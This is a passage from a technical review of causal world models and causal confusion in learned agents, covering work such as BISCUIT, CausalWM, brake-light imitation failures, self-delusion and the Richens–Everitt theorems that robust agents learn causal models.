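The kitchen's training data came from valid actions chosen at random, which limits confounding, as random driving did for the 2018 car-racing model. A recording of a cook at work would not have this advantage.

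Real images have proved much harder. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters. Five settings control the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained on labelled images could predict all five, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

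The test covered one method from each of three families, including the time-series family to which BISCUIT belongs, and none consistently recovered the settings. One method that learns from interventions was given 60,000 images, and the variables it learned had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, compared with 0.891 when a noise-free simulator produced the images. The method assumes that the same settings always give the same image, which isn't true of a flickering light and a real sensor. Noise doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because most of the methods also failed on the simulated images.

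### Joining the variables to a language model

Gkountouras and colleagues used BISCUIT to build a simulator that a language model could query while planning. They tested it in the same kind of simulated kitchen and in an 8 × 8 grid with cars, obstacles and traffic lights.

The language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, proposes an action in words, such as toggling the cyan traffic light. The causal world model encodes the current image as z and predicts the next z given the action. A small network trained on labelled images converts z into named variables, and fixed rules turn these into a sentence that describes, for example, a car's position. The language model then evaluates whether the new state is closer to the goal, and a search procedure repeats the process for other actions.

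In the baseline, the same language model also predicted the next state, using a description of the environment and two relevant examples.

| Test | With causal world model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 1 step, kitchen | 82% | 48% |
| Predicting 4 steps, kitchen | 63% | 11% |
| Predicting 1 step, grid | 95% | 39% |
| Predicting 8 steps, grid | 76% | 0.5% |
| Reaching a goal up to 4 steps away, kitchen | 44% | 11% |
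| Reaching a goal up to 8 steps away, grid | 42% | 6% |

The causal model predicted the effects of the agent picking up an object with 43% accuracy, compared with 69% for the baseline. Gkountouras and colleagues suspect that binary variables are better suited to a toaster than to an object's position in three dimensions. The model also needed a lot of data. In the grid, R² was 0.99 with a million image states but only 0.60 with 15,000.

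The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of causal understanding, although they regard it as doing so, because one system trained on a large dataset from the environment while the other saw only two examples in its prompt. An ordinary video predictor trained on the same random actions might have done just as well, since random actions already make its predictions interventional.

Follow-up work on this approach has been modest. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems that combine several language models, still listed extending it as future work. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a fairer comparison. Its main baseline is a non-causal world model that predicts from observed sequences, and one of the causal versions receives the true graph, so researchers can separate errors in finding the graph from other failures.

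*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem easier by specifying the variables in advance. The training images come with labels for quantities such as a domino's tilt, and the system learns to estimate these from new images. It then sets each variable to known values and fits a curve that corrects its estimates, so that a command to tilt the domino by 20 degrees refers to an actual tilt of 20 degrees. It uses further interventions to determine the directions of the arrows in the causal graph. In one domino test, adding 1,800 records from interventions was enough to recover the true graph, while adding the same number of observations left six arrows without a direction. Across eight tasks, the graphs had between zero and nine errors.

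### CausalWM, a robot model sold as causal

Aether AI is a start-up founded by Biwei Huang, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. In its press release *Beyond Correlation* (2026), the company presents its approach as grounded in causality rather than correlation. According to The Next Web's *The bet against bigger models*, the company aims to build a system that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it.

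Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWM*, describe the company's 16-billion-parameter video model for robots. They trained it on about 20,000 hours of video of human hands and robots handling objects. Given an image and an instruction, it works in three stages:

1. It predicts the optical flow, which is how far each point in the image moves between frames.
2. It predicts pointmaps, which give the position in space of whatever each pixel shows.
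3. It generates the video frames, using the first two predictions as additional input.

The developers chose these quantities and their order. "We do not attempt to identify unknown causal factors from data," they write, so CausalWM does not do causal representation learning in the sense used above. The order doesn't make the model causal either. As with heat, disk errors and outages, one could factor the same joint probabilities in the opposite order, with the video first and the flow last. In the physical scene, the flow and the pointmaps both result from how the objects and the camera move, so the flow doesn't cause the pointmaps. A robot can change either only by moving an object or the camera.

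Predicting motion and geometry first could still produce better videos. Xu and colleagues' main experiment doesn't settle this, because it keeps the chain and varies only the number of refinement steps per stage. Cutting the steps from 20 to 1 made generation five times faster and raised the score from 86.5 to 88.8 out of 100 on a benchmark where another AI model answers yes-or-no questions about the videos.

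CausalWM is best known for placing first on a robot benchmark in September 2026, with 66.04 points against 65.54 for the strongest rival in the published comparison. *TriWorldBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which has 500 episodes from 50 simulated two-armed tasks, such as stacking and pouring. For each episode, a model receives the first frame from each of three cameras, a written instruction and a sequence of robot actions, and must generate all three videos. The score combines 19 measures, including similarity to the recorded video, agreement between the cameras, plausible contact between objects, and image quality. CausalWM led clearly in image quality, with 43.2 against 38.7 for the next best model in the comparison, but came second in how accurately the robot's arms followed the recorded path.

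The benchmark tests predictions for a given action sequence but is a weak test of interventions. Each episode has only one action sequence, recorded during the task named in the instruction. A model could therefore score well by predicting what usually happens in that task, even if it would predict the same thing after a different action. CausalWM had also trained on 114 hours of video from RoboTwin 2.0, the simulation suite that supplies the benchmark's tasks.

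For this test, the developers also replaced the predicted intermediate stage with a video of the robot's movements, calculated from the commands and the robot's known geometry. The video already showed how the arms would move, so the model only had to predict how the rest of the scene would respond. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which presents another model described as causal, uses the same kind of video on this benchmark.

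A stronger test would start from one image and vary the action. If the gripper closes five centimetres short of the bottle, the bottle should stay where it is, even when the instruction is to pick it up. Since the tasks run in a simulator, Liu and colleagues could generate the correct video for each action and compare it with the model's prediction.

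## Why can a world model trained on an agent's logs mispredict the agent's actions?

A video model can ignore a robot's commands and still reproduce recorded videos well if each situation in the recordings goes with only one action. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this failure for world models in general. Suppose a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) produced the log. The transitions in the log then follow

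P(next state given state) = Σ_a P(next state given state, a) × π(a given state)

In states where the logging policy π nearly always picks the same action, a world model can fit the logged outcomes while ignoring its action input. It then predicts what happens under π, whichever action it is given.

A model can also predict the wrong effect for an action. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from soccer. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot goes in only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach studies match data that include positions but not health. In these data, half of all shots go in, because every player who chose to shoot was healthy. If the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will go in, because half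 of those players will be injured and injured players never score.

More match data of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes the similar point that a learned world model can fit the logs while attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and that its prediction error won't reveal this.

### Copying the brake light

The same problem affects imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions accurately, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the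 light is on.

The error is hard to spot. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the brake light in each frame reflects the driver's action one frame earlier, and the driver starts or stops braking 20 times. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will match the driver in 980 frames. On the road, it will never start braking by itself, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

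This network predicts the expert's action rather than the action's effect, so it is a policy, not a world model, but its error has a similar cause. The previous situation and the driver's previous action influence both what the dashboard shows now and what the driver does next. That makes the light a good predictor of braking, even though it doesn't cause the driver to brake.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the previous action. In the games, this information was a small symbol on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. Without the extra information, their performance approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they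 needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the networks that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better and played worse.

They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a near-photorealistic video game. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision figures have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the difference in distance is stronger evidence.

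To fix this, they searched for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a separate policy for each, so they trained one network with random subsets of the inputs switched off and an extra input marking which ones were off. They then ran the resulting policies in the environment and used regression to find which inputs went with a high total reward. In the hill and hopping tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes.

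The Atari games were harder because the method needs separate variables and the games provide pixels. Another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then removed the damage in two of the games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations, instead of running the policies, helped in the simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. Running candidate policies to find out which ones fail to brake is also risky.

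Later methods avoid some of these requirements by assuming more. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, so its method needs only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the system's starting state themselves and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one version of the problem works for another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert during training, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and attribute the failures to the policy's own mistakes, which lead it into situations that differ from the demonstrations, rather than to causal confusion.

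### Self-delusion

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still go wrong when it chooses actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

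Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. When the expert chooses, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ given a) = P(a given θ) × P(θ) ÷ Σ_θ′ P(a given θ′) × P(θ′)

P(a given θ) is 1 if a is the prize box and 0 otherwise, so the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model correctly predicts a prize every time.

Now let the model choose by sampling from its own predictions. It picks box 1 half the time. If it then updates on this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have become equally certain about box 2. But the model chose without knowing θ, so its probability of choosing a is some number q(a) that is the same wherever the prize is. This number cancels:

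P(θ given do(a)) = q(a) × P(θ) ÷ Σ_θ′ q(a) × P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2

The probability of a prize is therefore 1/2, not 1. The model should learn from the box's contents, but not from its own choice of box.

If the model chooses repeatedly, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's choice, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 being the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The failure divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the failure counts as evidence, and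 the probability falls to 8%.

Each version ran three times for 20 rounds. The version that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. The version that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

Language models generate text by the same kind of prediction, and their own earlier words become part of the input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. They argue that the user's words are observations and the model's words are interventions. This distinction matters little if the conversation already makes the hidden facts clear, but it can matter a lot if the conversation is ambiguous and the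 model can't collect more information.

Having an expert available during training can solve the problem. The model predicts the expert's action and takes an action of its own. Training then corrects it towards what the expert would have done at that point. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The method doesn't work with recordings alone. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with box 2 can't replace it, because the prize may have been in a different place. They considered learning from recordings alone an open problem that more data wouldn't solve.

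### When the model leaves out what its agent saw

A world model can make wrong predictions even when it is trained on the agent's own experience. Predicting every future image takes a lot of computation, so some agents use partial models, which predict only part of what comes next, such as the reward. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero uses one. Rezende and colleagues show that a partial model can be wrong because the agent chose its actions using observations that the model leaves out.

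In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns 0. Suppose the agent has made the better choice 90% of the time with each bear, and its model predicts the final reward from the actions alone. In the log, 90% of the hugs went to teddies, so the model's prediction for visiting the forest and hugging is

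0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

This beats staying at home, so the agent goes to the forest. But an agent that has decided in advance to hug whatever it meets gets only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average, and even an agent that always chose perfectly would average only 0.5.

A model that first predicts the bear and then the reward for hugging that bear avoids this error. Rezende and colleagues propose a correction that requires less computation. They record the agent's intended action and add it to the model. The agent sometimes takes a random action instead of the intended one, to explore. What the agent saw affects its action only through the intention, so the intention is suitable for back-door adjustment.

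Suppose the agent always intends the better action, and random exploration reverses it 10% of the time. The agent then intends to hug in half its encounters. A hug earns 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when it intended to run. The average for do(hug) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct. The model can also evaluate the plan of following the intention, which earns 0.5, so a planner stays at home.

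The exploration is essential because if the agent never hugged after intending to run, the log would contain no examples of hugging a grizzly. Designers can record other variables instead, such as the probability the agent gave each action or its whole internal state. These contain more information but are harder to predict. The corrected model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the actions and the recorded variable.

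Rezende and colleagues first tested the correction on 500 random policies in a version of the bear problem without the option of staying at home. The better the policy that produced the data, the more over-optimistic the uncorrected model became. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model correctly predicted food in about half of its simulated visits, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often. Planning with the uncorrected model also gave visibly lower scores in a small version of Pac-Man.

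MuZero's search method did surprisingly well in these tests, even with an uncorrected model. It also uses an estimate of the first action's long-run value, and this estimate is correct because the model is given the state in which the agent takes that action.

### When an agent's own experience is enough

The bear example seems to contradict Schulte and Poupart, who argue that an agent learning from its own interactions has no hidden confounders. Their proof requires the prediction to take into account everything that influenced the action, apart from independent noise. If x contains all the direct causes of action a and none of its effects, then

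P(y given x, a) = P(y given x, do(a))

An agent that learns online has access to these causes because they were its own inputs. Random exploration doesn't interfere, since the random draw affects the outcome only through the action. The partial model in the forest fails because its designers discarded the bear, which was one of the causes.

In the soccer example, the equation holds for a player who learns from their own shots and knows their own health. For a healthy player near the goal, the observed and interventional chances of scoring are both 1/2. The equation doesn't hold for the coach. Schulte and Poupart also describe a driving system that learns from drone footage showing where the cars are, but not the brake lights the drivers were reacting to.

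Learning from another agent's records is safe if everything relevant is visible to both the learner and the agent that produced them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was first trained on games between human masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program had the same information about the board as the players.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that data from an agent's own deployed policy have no unobserved confounding, so standard methods can use them to evaluate other policies. The agent must still have tried the actions those policies would take. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that a model can be exact for everything an agent has done and uncertain only about actions it hasn't tried.

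Online experience is also not enough to answer questions asked in hindsight. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a healthy player near the goal passes, and the team scores moments later. The goal implies that the goalkeeper was unfit, so if the player had shot instead, the shot would certainly have gone in. The ordinary prediction, which doesn't take the later goal into account, still gives such a shot a probability of 1/2. Revising that prediction based on the later goal requires a structural causal model.

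### Errors that spread between modules

Software agents often act through several connected services. In a shop, for example, an agent might have to coordinate payment and delivery. A wrong prediction about one service can make predictions about the others wrong too. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, by Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai, analyses this problem and presents a system called CausalCompose.

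Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the error of a model that has learned the log perfectly. When an agent imposes an action, the model's average squared error is at least the average of

(true mean under do(a) − mean predicted from the log)²

In the soccer example the bound is (1/4 − 1/2)² = 1/16, and a larger log doesn't reduce it. The model's full error is 1/4, of which 3/16 comes from chance and would remain even with the correct prediction.

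The second theorem describes how this error spreads through other modules, assuming linear effects. The error can grow with distance, but it does not always. If a prediction is off by 1 unit and each connection doubles the error, the error is 4 units after two connections, and the squared error is 16. If each connection halves the error, the squared error after two connections is 1/16. Errors that arrive by different routes can also cancel.

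CausalCompose tries to avoid these errors by learning which modules affect which. It looks for repeated cases where an action in one module precedes a change in another, with a consistent direction and delay, and adds an arrow to its graph. Song and Cai prove that the probability of missing any true arrow is at most

(number of true arrows) × e^(−Nqr)

where N is the number of opportunities to check each arrow, q is the chance that the relevant action occurs, and r is the chance that the system detects the response. With ten true arrows and q = r = 0.5, 22 opportunities per arrow give at least a 95% chance of finding them all.

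This guarantee covers only missing arrows, so a graph with an arrow between every pair of modules would satisfy it. A single false match adds a wrong arrow, because one successful check is enough to keep it. The evidence also comes from actions the agent chose for its own reasons. If a hidden cause regularly prompts an action and then changes another module, the direction and delay will be consistent even though the action has no effect on that module.

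According to a further theorem, a causal model that includes all the necessary arrows predicts better than the sequence model when the error from confounding is larger than the accumulated error of the causal model's mechanisms.

### Where the causal graph helped

Song and Cai's clearest results come from synthetic data. As they increased the strength of a hidden cause from 0 to 1, a sequence model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed near 0.040. The gap between the two models also grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as the predictions covered more steps. It didn't grow steadily with the depth of the graph. The gap was 3.39 at depth 1, 4.12 at depth 4, 3.31 at depth 6 and 4.24 at depth 8. The rank correlation between depth and the gap was 0.54 across six depths, which could easily be due to chance.

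The agent experiments used language models in simulated environments. τ-bench has customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, ALFWorld has household tasks, and API-Bank tests the use of software tools. CausalCompose uses a discovered graph and also checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Test | No world model | Sequence model | Discovered graph alone | True graph | CausalCompose |
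|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 38.10 | 33.33 | – | 52.38 | 54.86 |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.19 | 33.33 | – | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| ALFWorld | 41.79 | 37.31 | – | 42.54 | 49.55 |
| API-Bank | – | 3.61 | 4.64 | 5.67 | – |

The true graph helped considerably in the shop, where one service's state determines which actions are valid in another. In the household tasks, it was less than one point better than no world model at all. On the airline tasks, it did almost ten points worse than the sequence model. The gains on API-Bank were large in relative terms, but the agent still failed more than 94% of the tasks even with the true graph.

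CausalCompose performed best in all of Song and Cai's tests, but the graph may not be the main reason. CausalCompose also checks whether an action's prerequisites are in place, blocks actions with conflicting effects, and reports the results back to the language model. In separate τ-bench tests, highlighting the current goal in the prompt, without changing the graphs, raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with the discovered one. Immediate feedback, tested separately, raised success by 10 percentage points.

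The samples also seem small. Many of the τ-bench percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some versions attempted as few as 21 tasks per domain. If so, the true graph's deficit in the airline domain is two tasks. Song and Cai advise against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings. They also say that causal knowledge helped in dialogue and narrative settings, but they give no separate dialogue scores. The closest evidence is τ-bench, where the agent has to talk with a customer. None of the agent tests measured hidden confounding, so they don't show that removing it caused the gains.

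### Choosing a remedy

The soccer coach could start by recording what the players knew, such as their health. The coach would then learn that healthy players near the goal score with half their shots. But injured players never shoot, so the coach still wouldn't know the effect of ordering everyone to shoot. Recording works better for software agents, whose designers can log the intended action and add some exploration, than for human experts, who may react to things nobody thought to record.

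Randomising some actions doesn't require knowing what the actor took into account. If the coach ordered a shot in 40 randomly chosen chances near the goal, about 10 would go in, and the estimated scoring rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some of those shots would be bad choices, which are acceptable in a training match but might not be on a road or in a hospital.

The coach could instead model the hidden cause. This worked for the gambling machine because Ortega and colleagues gave the model the correct probabilities for the expert and the arms, but the coach would have to guess how well injured players shoot. If injured players score as often as healthy ones, the answer is 1/2, and if they never score, it is 1/4. The match data fit both assumptions equally well.

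If none of this is possible, the coach can report bounds on the scoring rate, which would be between 1/4 and 3/4 if everyone near the goal shot. That range is wide, but it would justify the order to shoot if the alternative were known to produce a goal less than 1/4 of the time.

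## Do capable agents and large pretrained models already contain causal models?

The models that failed in the soccer and brake-light examples did well in the conditions that produced their data. An agent that keeps choosing well after someone changes those conditions seems to need more than associations. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that it does, under certain assumptions. Only experiments can show whether today's large pretrained models are agents of this kind.

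Causal knowledge in a model can mean several things. A language model might state causal facts, such as that heat damages disks. It might reason correctly from a supplied causal graph, such as by calculating the 25% outage rate for do(restart). Or it might predict the effects of an action in a new situation. Judging an AI system's proposed actions requires predicting their effects, which a model may be unable to do even if it can state causal facts and reason from graphs.

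### What an agent's choices reveal

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision to maximise a payoff. The environment then changes, and the agent knows what has changed. The change might fix a variable at one value, shift all its values by the same amount, or pick at random between several such interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost every decision problem that meets their assumptions, the best decisions under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff.

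The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to the other. For example, suppose a company has one server, in a room that is hot on half of all nights. Heat causes disk errors, which occur on 70% of hot nights and 20% of cool ones. Each evening an agent decides whether to keep an engineer on site. Keeping the engineer earns 6 points whether or not there are disk errors. Sending the engineer home earns 10 points if there are no disk errors and 0 if there are. If p is the probability of disk errors, sending the engineer home earns 10 × (1 − p) points on average, so the agent should keep the engineer when p is above 0.4.

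An observer knows the payoffs and can see what the agent decides, but doesn't know any of the probabilities. The observer tells the agent that somebody will heat the room with probability q, and will otherwise fit a disk that is certain to have no errors. The probability of errors is now 0.7 × q. As q rises, a perfect agent switches to keeping the engineer when 0.7 × q reaches 0.4, which happens at q = 0.571. From this switch the observer can calculate

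P(errors given do(hot)) = 0.4 ÷ 0.571 = 0.70

For a cooled room, the observer uses a disk that is certain to have errors as the alternative. The probability of errors is then 0.2 × q + (1 − q), and the agent switches at q = 0.75. The observer solves for the unknown error rate:

P(errors given do(cool)) = (0.4 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20

The two rates differ, so heat affects disk errors. If disk errors heated the room instead, both rates would equal the ordinary error rate. The observer can find that rate in the same way, by leaving the room alone with probability q and fitting the error-free disk otherwise. The agent then switches at q = 0.889, which gives an ordinary error rate of 0.45. This is halfway between 0.20 and 0.70, so the room must be hot on half of all nights. The observer has now recovered the whole causal model from the agent's yes-or-no decisions.

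The general proof starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes. It also covers imperfect agents. If the agent may lose up to 0.5 points per decision (its regret), it can choose either way when p is between 0.35 and 0.45. A switch at q = 0.571 shows only that the error rate in a heated room is between 0.61 and 0.79. Doubling the permitted regret doubles the width of this range. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

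They also proved the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret after any of these changes. So for an agent of this kind, learning to cope with the changes is equivalent to learning the causal model.

### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that no single decision is best in every possible environment. Otherwise, an agent could always make that decision without learning anything. The set of variables must include every common cause, although the agent needn't observe them all. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a variable changes the spread of payoffs but not their average. Decisions that maximise the average payoff can't reveal such a variable.

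A more restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects the payoff. Keeping an engineer on site satisfies this assumption because the engineer's presence doesn't cause or prevent disk errors. Restarting a server violates it because the restart changes the risk of an outage, which affects the payoff. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension to tasks with mediation, in which the agent's actions affect its environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from these agents.

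The strongest assumption is that the agent copes with every change on the list, for every variable. One could object that this assumes the conclusion, since an agent that chooses well after any intervention must already know a lot about interventions. Richens and Everitt reply that each decision depends only on how the average payoff responds. Surprisingly, these decisions are enough to work out how the hidden variables affect one another.

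The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent, however large, can learn it from them, so none can cope with all the changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. Without experimenting on the patients, the doctor can judge their risks well only by knowing what the treatment does to their diseases and symptoms.

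An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is much weaker than the claim it is often cited to prove, that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, since a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem.

### New goals in a familiar environment

Many agents face new goals more often than new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. The result applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities, where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

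A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

An observer can estimate a transition probability by seeing which of two results an agent pursues. Suppose restarting a server with a severe fault keeps it running with probability 0.6, and the agent must find such a server and restart it on ten occasions. The agent can aim for either at most r successful restarts or more than r, and its actions show which it is pursuing. With r = 5, the probability of more than five successes is 63%, so a perfect agent aims for that. With r = 6, the probability of at most six is 62%, so the agent switches.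 The switch at 6 out of 10 implies that the probability of success is roughly between 0.55 and 0.64. With 100 restarts, the switch would come at 60, and the range would narrow to between 0.594 and 0.604.

For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate of a transition probability P is wrong by at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

For P = 0.6, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is 0.07. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned P to within about 0.02 if its goals have a depth of 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same depth of 101 and failure rate of 0.1 allow an error of almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the requirement while knowing very little about rare accidents.

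The team also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate results needn't have learned any transition probabilities. To reach a state in one step, it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. Similarly, the company's manager only has to know whether restarting or not restarting has the lower outage rate to choose between them.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. These agents did not meet the theorem's assumption, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but real environments have far more than 20 states.

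The recovered model is implicit in the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do for every history and goal. The proof doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it decides. If the recovery fails, the agent may still have a model, since it may know the environment well but plan badly. Richens and colleagues nonetheless suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to make those agents safer.

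### Why transition probabilities are not enough

The 2025 theorem yields less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose an agent sees the temperature and the disk errors once an hour, and its only actions are to restart the server or leave it alone. Whichever it does, the next hour has these probabilities:

| | Disk errors | No disk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hot room | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Cool room | 0.10 | 0.40 |

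An agent with these numbers can plan for any goal involving restarts, heat and errors without knowing whether heat causes the errors within the hour or errors heat the room. The numbers fit both causal graphs. But installing a cooler reduces the error rate from 45% to 20% if heat causes the errors, and leaves it at 45% if errors heat the room.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Because the agent in their setting sees the whole state, the transition probabilities give the effects of its available actions, which may be all someone needs to judge those actions. The causal graph matters when an action is new or when someone has changed how the environment works. In most real settings, the agent can't see the whole state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what it would then have to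 learn about the hidden part.

### Taxi routes without a map

The theorems apply to agents that meet demanding standards, and a network can predict extremely well without meeting them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping disks until the board is full, a program with no information about the board can pick one of the seven columns at random and make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It would therefore score almost perfectly on a test that only checks whether its next move is legal.

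The team then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions based on New York taxi rides. The street map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal activity also appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

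Two stricter tests compared whole routes:

- Compression: two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations.
- Distinction: two routes that end at different intersections should allow different continuations, even if the next few turns could be the same.

The tests showed that the networks were far from having learned the street map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the team introduced detours. A detour is an intervention on the route, so this failure is consistent with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which guarantee a model only in agents that can cope with such changes.

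### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits almost perfectly, but only Isaac Newton's laws explained them and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network makes the same step from predicting orbits to learning the laws behind them. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were accurate even for systems it had never seen.

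They then trained the network further on a small dataset that gave the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, because the force depends only on the masses and positions. But this network predicted the forces poorly. The team searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity. When they repeated this on different samples of solar systems, they got different laws.

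The team's more general test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network generalizes from a small amount of new information. For the board game Othello, a tester randomly labels every board position 0 or 1, shows the network a few labelled games, and repeats this with many sets of labels. A network that represents the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves, and should not consistently give the same label to games that reach different positions.

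The networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which they had originally learned to predict. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the board.

Earlier work on Othello looked more promising. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict legal moves. When the researchers edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside its training data. The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain usable information about the board without relying on it when learning something new.

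The taxi and orbit networks are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the true mechanism. But each network learned from a single kind of sequence, so they don't show what a model trained on much of the internet has learned.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

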